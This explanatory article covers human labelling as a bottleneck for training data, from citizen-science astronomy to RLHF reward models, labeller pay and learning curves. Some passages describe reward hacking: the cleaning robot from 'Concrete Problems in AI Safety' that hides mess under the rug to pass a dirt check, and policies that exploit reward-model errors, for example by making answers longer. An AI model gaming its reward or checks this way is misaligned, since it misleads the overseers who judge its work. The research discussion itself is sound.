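# Human feedback as a bottleneck on training data: why labelling falls behind, and how to get more from each label

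## Labels, labellers and learning from human judgements

Many AI systems learn from examples that people have judged. A person, called a labeller, looks at a photograph, a medical scan or a pair of chatbot answers and records a judgement about it, called a label. A training program then adjusts the system, called a model, until its outputs match a large number of labels. Telescopes, scanners and language models produce material much faster than people can label it. Human feedback then becomes a bottleneck, because a model that depends on labels can use only the material that people have labelled.

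### What a label records

A label can be as simple as a name. Galaxy Zoo, an online project in which volunteers classify galaxies from telescope images, offered six classes in its first round: elliptical, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, merger, "other" (such as an edge-on galaxy), and a class for stars and objects the volunteer could not classify. Nearly 100,000 people took part, according to *Deep learning from the crowd Fundamentals of morphological galaxy classification* (2026), and they gave each image 38 answers on average. The labelled set has 667,944 objects, so volunteers gave roughly 25 million answers. Labelling throughput is the number of items a project finishes labelling per unit of time, so all the answers for one galaxy count as one labelled item.

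Volunteers often disagree, so a galaxy's label is usually a set of fractions. If 30 out of 38 people choose "clockwise spiral", the galaxy gets 0.79 for that class, and a model can learn to predict 0.79 instead of a plain yes. The fraction is also a rough guide to difficulty. *Galaxy Zoo* (2025) notes that Zoobot, a model astronomers train on these votes, tends to go wrong where volunteers are split, at fractions between 0.4 and 0.6, and becomes more accurate as the fraction nears 0 or 1. Labels can also have more structure. *The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy* (2026) describes a later round in which volunteers answered up to eleven questions about a galaxy's shape, with each answer determining the next question.

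Outlining a tumour takes more work than simpler kinds of labelling. A radiologist goes through a scan slice by slice and traces the tumour's edge, and the label is every pixel inside the line. A model trained on many such outlines can propose one for a new patient. Tumours often blur into the healthy tissue around them, so two competent specialists may draw the line in different places, and the scan alone may not show which is right.

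The usual label for chatbots is a preference comparison. A labeller reads two answers to the same prompt (the user's question or instruction) and marks the better one, sometimes on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Choosing between two answers is much easier than writing a good one. But the preferred answer may not be correct, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook. If both answers are wrong, the labeller picks the less wrong one.

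### Crowds and experts

Galaxy Zoo relies on crowd labellers, people without professional training in the subject. Any one volunteer may well be mistaken, so the project pools many answers. Pooling cancels mistakes that people make independently, but not mistakes that everybody makes. For example, the arms of a small, faint or distant spiral may not show in the image, and volunteers are then likely to call the galaxy elliptical, however many of them look at it. *Deep learning from the crowd Fundamentals of morphological galaxy classification* explains that astronomers can correct for this afterwards by estimating how far the votes for distant galaxies have shifted. The estimate assumes that galaxies of a given size and luminosity come in the same mixture of shapes at every distance, and the correction is only as accurate as that assumption.

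Outlining a tumour requires an expert, a labeller with professional training in the subject. Experts are scarce and expensive, so projects tend to save them for work that a crowd cannot do. Part of that work is to settle the correct labels for gold-standard items, which a project can then use to measure the accuracy of its crowd labellers and its models.

People paid to compare chatbot answers do not fit neatly under either heading. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a screening test, detailed written instructions and a shared chat room where labellers could ask questions. Even so, the labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, which the researchers considered high for so complex a task. A separate group, hired without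 the screening test, agreed 77% of the time, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. The more likely cause is that the task often has no single right answer.

### The RLHF loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using preference comparisons. In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a number (the reward) for how well it did, and shifts towards whatever scores higher. Nobody can write a formula for how helpful a chatbot's answer is, so RLHF estimates the reward from people's choices between answers. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, called the policy, and repeat the following steps.

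1. A prompt comes in, say a request to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue.
2. The policy writes two answers, A and B. Chance plays a part in its choice of words, so the answers differ.
3. A labeller reads both and chooses A.
4. A second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of such choices to give any answer a score, with higher scores for the answers that people would prefer.
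5. The policy writes answers to further prompts, and the reward model scores them in place of a person. The training algorithm then changes the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Only step 3 needs a labeller, and the other steps run as fast as the computers allow. For InstructGPT, people first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts to train the initial policy. The reward model then learned from comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, and the last step used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The labelling brought a large improvement. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model OpenAI had started from.

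Ouyang and colleagues also changed step 3 to get more out of each reading. Their labellers ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt instead of two. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36, but these comparisons overlap heavily and carry less information than the same number of separate ones. When the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it memorised its examples and did worse on new ones. Processing all the comparisons from each prompt together stopped the overfitting.

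The reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained too hard to raise its score ends up exploiting the reward model's errors. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts far from its starting point. They also go back to step 3 for new comparisons as the policy changes, because different models write in different ways and a reward model is most reliable on the kind of answer it was trained on. Old comparisons therefore lose some of their value with each new model. Lambert treats labels on the current family of models as the best data for RLHF, and he describes suppliers who deliver comparisons in weekly batches during training.

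### From choices to scores

Step 4 requires a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose that A scores 1 and B scores 0. Then exp(1) is 2.718 and exp(0) is 1, and the probability is 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73%. Under these scores roughly one labeller in four would still choose B.

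Only the gap between the scores matters. Scores of 101 and 100 also give 73%, a gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. A single score therefore doesn't show how good an answer is. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand, shifting all the scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged 0.

The training algorithm fits the reward model's scores to the labellers' choices. For each comparison, it computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the labeller's actual choice. If answer A scores 1 and answer B scores 0, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. The algorithm adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty over all comparisons, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*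 (Lambert, 2025) derives this penalty from the principle of maximum likelihood, under which the best scores are those that make the recorded choices most probable.

Under this formula, two people can disagree without either making a mistake. If each independently chooses A with a probability of 73%, they will agree in only about 61% of cases (0.73² + 0.27²). Such disagreement also limits how accurately a reward model can be expected to predict labellers' choices. In an experiment with InstructGPT's labellers, reward models predicted the choices of the people they had learned from about 72% of the time and those of other labellers about 70% of the time. These figures are close to the rate at which labellers agreed with each other.

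### Rewards from programs and from other models

Some tasks need no labeller because a program can check the answer. The reward is then called verifiable. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The checker extracts the final number from the model's answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run the model's code on inputs with known results. For instance, a function meant to return Fibonacci numbers has to return 55 for the tenth. Many different pieces of code can pass the tests, so the method does not depend on a single correct text.

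People still have to find or write the problems and tests, or at least the programs that generate them, but only once. Training can then reuse the same problem hundreds or thousands of times, with a new attempt and a new reward each time. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made this kind of training prominent in 2024 and 2025, and it now takes up a growing share of the computing that goes into leading models. Developers still use human preferences too. The last stage of R1's training combined verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences, since no program can check whether an explanation is clear or a letter is tactful.

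Developers can also use AI feedback for such qualities, with a model doing the judging. The best-known early case is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A language model receives two answers and a principle from a human-written list, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. A reward model then learns from these choices as it would from a labeller's. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent.

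Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, and AI feedback the reverse. Model judges tend, for example, to favour their own answers over those of other models. Collecting more labels averages out noise, but the trained model learns any bias that all the labels share. Lambert recommends trying AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human labels eventually.

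### A limited budget of oversight

AI safety researchers were writing about the shortage of human judgement well before chatbots made it a commercial problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) called the problem "scalable oversight" and illustrated it with a robot that cleans an office. Its designers want it to maximise how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. Users don't have time to do this for every training attempt, so the robot has to learn from quicker checks, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible. It can pass the check for visible dirt by hiding the mess under the rug.

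They proposed to study this with an agent, the program that acts and learns, that sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, although its performance on all of them counts. An agent that learned only from the attempts with a visible reward would learn very slowly. A better one would work out which easily obtained signals predict the reward, and when to trust them. The robot might find that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" is a good substitute for a detailed evaluation, and later that checking for dirt is a good substitute for asking. It might also ask for evaluations where they would teach it most, which is called active learning. These were proposals for research, and the first experiment they suggested, a simple control task with the reward visible on a random 10% of attempts, had not yet been done.

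A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported results with real people. The agents controlled simulated robots or played Atari video games without access to the true reward or the game's score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip. Each choice took three to five seconds on average. A reward model learned from these choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, modified to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. The feedback covered less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment.

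On the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for agents to perform nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agents improved on most of the seven games, but in Qbert they never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips and land upright, a behaviour for which no reward formula existed. This took 900 comparisons, which the researchers supplied themselves in under an hour.

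Christiano and colleagues also found that when they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. RLHF for chatbots needs new comparisons during training for much the same reason.

The researchers estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labour, for 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were similar, they thought further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns. That was reasonable for clips that anyone could judge in a few seconds, at less than a cent per comparison. It does not apply to chatbot answers, for which Lambert's 2026 figures are more than a hundred times higher.

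The meaning of "scalable oversight" has widened. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that by 2022 researchers were using the term for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Researchers have made progress on that problem in limited settings. But *Comprehension Audits* found no literature on the older question of how to stretch human attention over a large volume of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated AI research.

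## Why labelling falls behind the supply of data

Four quantities determine how many items a project can label in a day:

items per day = (labellers × working time per labeller) / (answers per item × time per answer)

If 100 volunteers each give ten minutes a day, they supply 60,000 seconds of work. At five seconds per answer and 15 answers per image, each image takes 75 seconds, so the volunteers can finish 800 images a day. If 1,000 new images arrive daily, the backlog grows by 200 a day, or 73,000 a year. It keeps growing as long as arrivals exceed capacity, however small the gap. Doubling the number of volunteers, or roughly halving the number of answers per image, would raise capacity to about 1,600 images a day and shrink the backlog.

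### A backlog of asteroid images

Active Asteroids, a project on the volunteer website Zooniverse, has a backlog of this kind. Its volunteers look at small images of known asteroids and similar bodies and say whether each object has a tail or a hazy envelope, as a comet would. Chandler, Trujillo and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Active Asteroids Citizen Science Program* that volunteers gave an average of 12,770 answers a day. About 5.4% of these went to training images, for which the astronomers already knew the answer. That left about 12,080 answers a day for new images, and at 15 answers per image the volunteers finished about 805 images a day.

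Meanwhile, the project's software extracts about 5,000 suitable new images a day from the archive of a telescope camera in Chile. About 18 million were already waiting after the software had discarded images too faint or too crowded to be useful. At their average rate, volunteers would need about sixty years to label them, even if no new ones arrived. With new images arriving, volunteers could clear the backlog only by working at a rate like that of the project's launch day.

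| | At the average rate | At the launch-day rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per day | 12,770 | 129,338 |
| Images finished per day | 805 | about 8,000 |
| New images per day | about 5,000 | about 5,000 |
| Daily change in the backlog | grows by about 4,200 | shrinks by about 3,000 |
| Time to clear 18 million images | never | about 16 years |

The project would need about 79,000 answers a day, six times its average, to keep up with the new images. That average is a little high because it leaves out days with fewer than 1,000 answers, most of which fell when the volunteers had run out of images to look at. Over all 671 days from the launch to the last count, the project's 6.5 million answers come to about 9,800 a day.

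### What holds capacity down

The number of labellers depends partly on publicity. Launch day brought ten times the average number of answers, and no later day matched it. Chandler and colleagues attribute some of the variation to media coverage and their own newsletters. Labelling can also stall between batches. The astronomers upload about 22,000 images at a time, and thousands of willing volunteers may have to wait while a few experts study the last results and prepare the next set.

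Training takes up part of every newcomer's effort. On Active Asteroids, training images make up about 50% of a volunteer's first ten images, 20% of the next forty, 10% of the next fifty, and 5% after that. Someone who leaves after ten images has usually answered only about five that the project needed. Training images make up 5.4% of the total, close to the 5% minimum, so most answers must come from people who stayed past the early stages.

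Fatigue limits working time, most obviously in paid work. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller and vice-president of a labour group in Nairobi, describes people working 20 hours a day or six days a week and developing eye and back problems, anxiety and depression. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reports that some of the work is itself distressing, such as outlining wounds in photographs of crime scenes. This testimony is good evidence that long hours harm labellers, but it includes no figures for how much fatigue slows them down or how many more mistakes they make, so fatigue is hard to put into the formula.

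Repeated answers have the largest effect on Active Asteroids, because collecting 15 per image divides the number of images it can label by 15. The project needs them because single answers are unreliable. Only about one main-belt asteroid in 10,000 shows comet-like activity, yet about 35% of the volunteers answered "yes" to more than a fifth of their images. Pooling 15 answers, giving more weight to volunteers who did well on the training images, narrowed 406,082 images down to 4,171 candidates. Astronomers still had to check these candidates, about 1% of the images, and judged 526 worth investigating.

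Finally, the rules for labelling can change during the work. Gravity Spy, another Zooniverse project, asks volunteers to classify "glitches", which are short bursts of noise in gravitational-wave detectors. New kinds of glitch appear as physicists adjust the detectors and as conditions around them change. The project started with 19 classes, and by 2023 volunteers could choose among 27 (Zevin, Jackson and colleagues, 2023, *Gravity Spy*). A glitch that volunteers once filed under "none of the above" may belong to a class that somebody identified later. If the project asks volunteers to label it again, they have less time for new glitches.

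### Instruments that outpace people

Between 2015 and 2020, Gravity Spy accumulated more than 1.4 million glitches, about one for every minute of observing. At that rate, a detector that ran without a break would add about 1,440 a day. If each glitch needed 15 answers, as on Active Asteroids, volunteers would need to give about 21,600 answers a day. Gravity Spy needs far fewer because a model first guesses what each glitch is, and the project counts that guess alongside the volunteers' answers.

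In *Integrating Human and Machine Intelligence in Galaxy Morphology Classification Tasks*, Beck, Scarlata and colleagues (2018) wrote that two sky surveys then in preparation, Euclid and the Legacy Survey of Space and Time (LSST), would together image more than a billion new galaxies. Even if only 0.1% of the images showed enough detail to classify, they estimated, Galaxy Zoo would need more than sixty years to get through those millions of images at its rate at the time.

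The projection depends heavily on what "millions" means. In the same paper, a more efficient way of combining volunteers' votes classified 226,124 galaxies in 92 days of project time, nearly five times as fast as Galaxy Zoo's original method. This suggests that the original method classified roughly 500 galaxies a day. At that rate, one million galaxies, or 0.1% of a billion, would take about five and a half years, and sixty years would cover about 11 million, or 1% of a billion. The projection therefore holds if the surveys produce about 11 million usable images, or if Galaxy Zoo had become much slower by 2018. It also assumes that the method stays the same, although the paper's purpose was to propose a faster one.

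The gap is wider for asteroids. Chandler and colleagues estimated that LSST would record about 4 million sightings of asteroids and other minor planets each night, and that their software would keep about 1.2 million of them. Volunteers would need 150 days to label one night's images at the launch-day rate, and about four years at the average rate.

### Answers on demand

A language model can write another thousand answers to the same prompt whenever a developer asks for them, whereas a telescope takes only a certain number of images a night. The supply of answers is limited only by the available computing power, so developers who use RLHF have to decide how small a fraction of the answers people will see.

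Judging the answers also becomes harder as models improve. A blurred galaxy is as hard to classify this year as it was last year, but a better chatbot makes less obvious mistakes, which take more time and knowledge to find. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, gives the example of models that pass bar exams and still invent case law. Any reader can see whether a legal answer is fluent, but somebody has to look up a precedent to catch that it was invented, and it takes a lawyer to notice that a real one does not apply. Judging medical advice likewise requires medical training.

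AI companies now also pay professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading answers to a prompt. People who do this work told The Verge that it was not unusual to spend ten hours or more on a single rubric. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on people who train AI to do their old jobs, describes a writer who did similar work with several hundred others. They wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

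Ten hours is about 9,000 times as long as Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed to choose between two video clips. The ratio overstates the growth in effort, because one rubric can be used to grade any number of answers to its prompt, whereas a comparison covers only one pair. But each new kind of task needs a new rubric, which in the formula means much more time per answer and far fewer people able to give one.

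### The market for expert labellers

Pay reflects the change. After ChatGPT's release, OpenAI drew criticism because Kenyan labellers who had helped make it less toxic earned less than $2 an hour (Fortune, 2024). Simple tasks still pay little. In 2025 a Venezuelan labeller living in Colombia earned 5 to 25 US cents per task, according to Dawn, while a subsidiary of the labelling company Scale AI offered experts in subjects like biology $30 to $50 an hour.

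Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate models, advertised an average of $86 an hour in January 2026. Offers on its site ranged from $10 for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts (Angelo, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*, 2026). By October, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026).

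Total spending is uncertain. Investors and industry insiders gave The Verge rough estimates of more than $10 billion for 2025, most of it from about five companies. The consultancy Grand View Research estimated the whole data-labelling sector at $3.8 billion in 2024, so either spending rose very quickly or the two figures cover different things. Chinese companies buy from the same suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with US labelling firms.

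Mercor's annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026, and in November investors valued the company at $20 billion (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*). About 91% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from companies that build AI models, and it pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

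At these prices, even very large sums buy a modest amount of labelling time. If two thirds of $10 billion went to labellers at $86 an hour, it would pay for about 78 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 39,000 full-time employees. The actual number of hours is probably higher because some of the work is done by cheaper crowd workers, but an AI company still has to pay for each additional hour of an expert's time.

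At the end of 2025, AI labs were spending more on human data than ever and buying datasets for increasingly specific uses, according to Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Mercor's revenue in 2026 also suggests that spending is growing. Kang told The Verge that if the labs were right about where AI is heading, models would instead need less human labour as they improved, and eventually none. Some researchers expect simulated software environments, in which models practise tasks and learn from the results, to replace part of the human feedback. Mercor bought a company that builds these environments in July. People still have to decide what counts as success in each one.

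### How far money can close the gap

When the judgements are easy, a project with too few labellers can largely solve the problem by hiring more. At one cent per answer, slightly more than Christiano and colleagues' estimate for a comparison of two clips, 15 answers for each of the 18 million waiting asteroid images would cost $2.7 million, and labelling the 5,000 new images that arrive each day would cost $750 a day. This assumes that paid workers would be as fast and as accurate as the volunteers. On these figures, Active Asteroids could clear its backlog and keep up with new images if it had the money. LSST would strain a much larger budget, since labelling a single night's 1.2 million images would cost $180,000.

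Labs have also bought a great deal of expert work. Mercor paid its contractors about $2 million a day in January 2026. By August it was paying them more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run, according to people in the data industry. If each took ten hours, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours and cost $86 million at Mercor's average January rate of $86 an hour. A leading AI company can afford that, but $4 million a day buys only about 46,500 hours at the same rate, so the job would occupy Mercor's entire workforce for about three weeks.

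The evidence that experts are scarce is mixed. Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, according to its chief executive, Foody, in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026). He has an interest in making the pool look large, and only about 30,000 professionals work on the platform in a given week. Even so, many people want the work, including professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). The writer in the Chinese feature first joined a project with several hundred people on it. It stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. Garrett Lord, who runs the rival supplier Handshake, said in 2025 that demand exceeded what his company could meet, but the limits he described were office staff and desks.

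Scarcity is more plausible within narrow specialisms. A company can find thousands of people who write competently about marketing within days, but if it needs specialists in a rare disease, it can only recruit from those who exist, and most of them already have jobs. Higher pay can persuade them to give up an evening or a day a week, but training new specialists takes years. The $400 an hour for attorneys is consistent with scarcity, although it may just reflect what good lawyers charge their clients.

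AI labs' spending may make the shortage worse for projects outside the industry. A hospital that wants radiologists to outline tumours competes for their spare hours with companies that can pay far more. Outlining old scans for a model also takes time that radiologists could spend reading new patients' scans.

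## How a shortage of labels limits what a model learns

Labels bring diminishing returns. The first few thousand usually improve a model quickly, and later ones improve it more and more slowly. A learning curve plots the model's error on new examples against the number of labels it learned from. A common formula for its shape is

error = a × n^(-b) + c

where n is the number of labels. The constant a sets the overall size of the error, and b sets how steeply the error falls as labels accumulate. The last term, c, is the error that remains however many labels a project collects, for example because some galaxies are too blurred for anyone to classify.

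Suppose b is 0.25 and c is 0. Halving the error then takes 16 times as many labels, because 16^(-0.25) is 0.5. Active Asteroids finishes about 800 images a day. A project with 1,000 labels needs 15,000 more to halve its model's error, which takes about 19 days at that rate. The next halving needs another 240,000 labels and takes 300 days, and the one after that takes about 13 years.

Labelling twice as fast would halve each of these times. But on any given date, the faster project's model would have only about 16% less error, since 2^(-0.25) is about 0.84.

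### How steep real learning curves are

The exponent b has to be measured, and small differences in it matter a great deal. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on portions of the same datasets, roughly doubling the portion each time. They measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas earlier theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1.

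| b | Where the value comes from | Labels needed to halve the error (c = 0) | Time from 1,000 labels at 800 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Theory | 4 times as many | 4 days |
| 0.35 | Highest measured | 7 times | 8 days |
| 0.25 | The example above | 16 times | 19 days |
| 0.128 | Machine translation | 225 times | 9 months |
| 0.07 | Lowest measured | 20,000 times | 68 years |

Better model designs lowered the multiplier a but left the exponent b unchanged. With b at 0.25, a design that cuts the error by 16% helps as much as doubling the number of labels, but halving the error after that still takes 16 times as many labels.

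The formula fits only the middle of the curve. Hestness and colleagues describe an early region in which a model has too few examples to do much better than guess, and a late one in which its error levels off near c. Well before the error reaches that floor, the floor increases the number of labels needed for further progress. If the error is 20% and c is 5%, halving the error to 10% means cutting the reducible part from 15% to 5%. With b at 0.25, that takes 81 times as many labels, compared with 16 times as many if c were zero.

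One explanation for the slow decline is that some kinds of item are rare. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) compares two simple cases. If there are K equally common kinds of item, the share a model has not yet mastered after n random examples is e^(-n/K). With 1,000 kinds, that is 37% after 1,000 examples and 5% after 3,000. If a few kinds are common and many are rare, the curve becomes a power law like the formula above, because most new labels go to kinds the model has already mastered. As an extreme example, one main-belt asteroid in 10,000 shows comet-like activity, so a project that labelled 800 random main-belt asteroids a day would find a new active one about every twelve days. According to the paper, choosing examples instead of drawing them at random can restore the faster, exponential curve, and so can a clear gap between classes.

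*LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves from many classification datasets, includes models whose error rises for a while as they get more data. Rescaling the input features fixes some of these cases. To estimate what another 10,000 labels would bring, a project should therefore train on portions of the labels it already has and look at the trend, but be cautious about extending it far.

### What a policy does with a poor reward model

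When a policy exploits the errors of its reward model, the reward model's score can keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when this happens. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT work, the "gold" model, instead of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised answers against a small reward model and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

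They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, leaves the policy as it is: the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In both cases they measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the policy's usual ones with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score is close to

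best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how fast quality rises at first, β describes how fast over-optimisation reduces the gain, and log is the natural logarithm. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls.

With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. Choosing among more answers reduces the gain. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.2, the peak moves to about 1,400 answers and the gain there rises to 1.25.

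Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, although α and β followed a less regular pattern than they did when the reward model's size varied. Training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement over training on them once, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

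Gao and colleagues suggest that the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if the longer answer was better in every comparison people made, the reward model may learn that length is good in itself. The policy will then keep making answers longer, well after readers stop benefiting.

The 2022 experiments left open how the best achievable quality depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose an answer. In their theory, M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and a fraction p of those are suitable for any given prompt. A policy can do no better than pick the best of them. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain over an average answer is at most

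σ × √(2 × log(1 + 2pM))

The gain grows slowly with the number of comparisons, M. If it is proportional to the square root of log M, going from 1,000 to 16,000 comparisons raises it by 18%, and going from there to 256,000 raises it by another 13%.

The theory assumes that the quality of each answer is unrelated to the quality of the others, but a real reward model can generalise from similar answers, so the experiments are the more important evidence. In them, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the peak gain closely followed the predicted curve. Growth proportional to M or its square root fitted much worse, while growth proportional to log M, which is also slow, fitted almost as well.

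Under the same theory, the KL divergence allowed during optimisation should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, a developer with 16 times as many comparisons can therefore choose among roughly 16 times as many answers before over-optimisation sets in. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human labels or by training a policy. The law also assumes that nobody uses earlier results to decide which pairs to compare next.

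### Comparisons go out of date

Unlike labels on a fixed set of images, preference comparisons lose value as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that RLHF can miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers. Because a reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, the one that best fits preferences over the old answers is generally not the one that best fits preferences over the new answers.

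The researchers' remedy is to give more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's output. If the policy has become three times as likely to write one answer in a pair and twice as likely to write the other, that comparison counts six times as much. These ratios vary enormously for whole answers, so the researchers shrank them heavily. Retraining the reward model this way raised a small summarisation model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6% without new labels. A larger reward model both labelled the comparisons and judged the results.

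That improvement probably came mainly from a change to the drift penalty rather than from reweighting. The method penalizes drift from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate comparison with one run of each variant, standard training scored 59.6%, changing only the penalty raised the score to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

Collecting new comparisons is the more direct solution. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of training, each with new comparisons of the latest policy's answers. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round. The best results came from training the reward model on all the comparisons so far, which also gave it the most data. When the researchers kept the amount of data constant, a mixture of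 old and new comparisons still did slightly better than new ones alone.

Slow labelling does more harm under these conditions than the learning curve suggests. The weekly deliveries that Lambert describes typically run for six weeks, and the developer hopes for the largest improvements from the later batches. At 800 comparisons a day, the contract provides 33,600. If the developer updates the policy every week, only 5,600 of those compare outputs from the latest version. At 200 a day, only 1,400 would, which is below the 2,000 or so that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed before they learned anything useful. Older comparisons would help fill the gap, but they would become less useful as the policy changed.

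Delays by the developer have the same effect. Lambert warns that comparisons often go stale when a team cannot train on them immediately. Suppliers schedule work in sought-after areas such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead, so a team that falls behind can't simply postpone the labelling.

Comparisons of another model's answers sometimes work better, however. *InCo-DPO* (2025) used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A lightly trained 7-billion-parameter model improved more from comparisons of a much stronger model's answers than from comparisons of its own, presumably because the stronger model's answers were better than those it could write. Models that had already had thorough instruction training improved more from comparisons of their own answers. Most commercial developers work with models of this second kind, so they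 have good reason to pay for new comparisons of their own models' answers.

### More labels or more informative ones

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), the data that stopped helping were prompts for training the policy, which need no human labels. Yet the paper is often cited for the view that more preference data does little for RLHF, as in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts and kept the reward model fixed. Scores on mathematics and coding tests rose quickly and then levelled off, while the reward model's score kept climbing. Over-optimisation could produce this pattern, and Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate reward models are a cause.

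In a separate experiment, the researchers trained reward models on up to 40 solutions to each of 11,000 mathematics questions, then tested how well the models picked the best of several new answers. Adding questions and adding solutions both improved the results, but for the same total number of solutions, it was better to have more questions with fewer solutions each. These labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result may not carry over to matters of taste. On a test of general chat quality, a larger reward model led to a worse policy than a smaller one, which the researchers attributed to the larger model overfitting noise in the preference data.

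Adding more prompts can also make results worse. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected training prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered performance. The paper concludes that good prompts are scarce.

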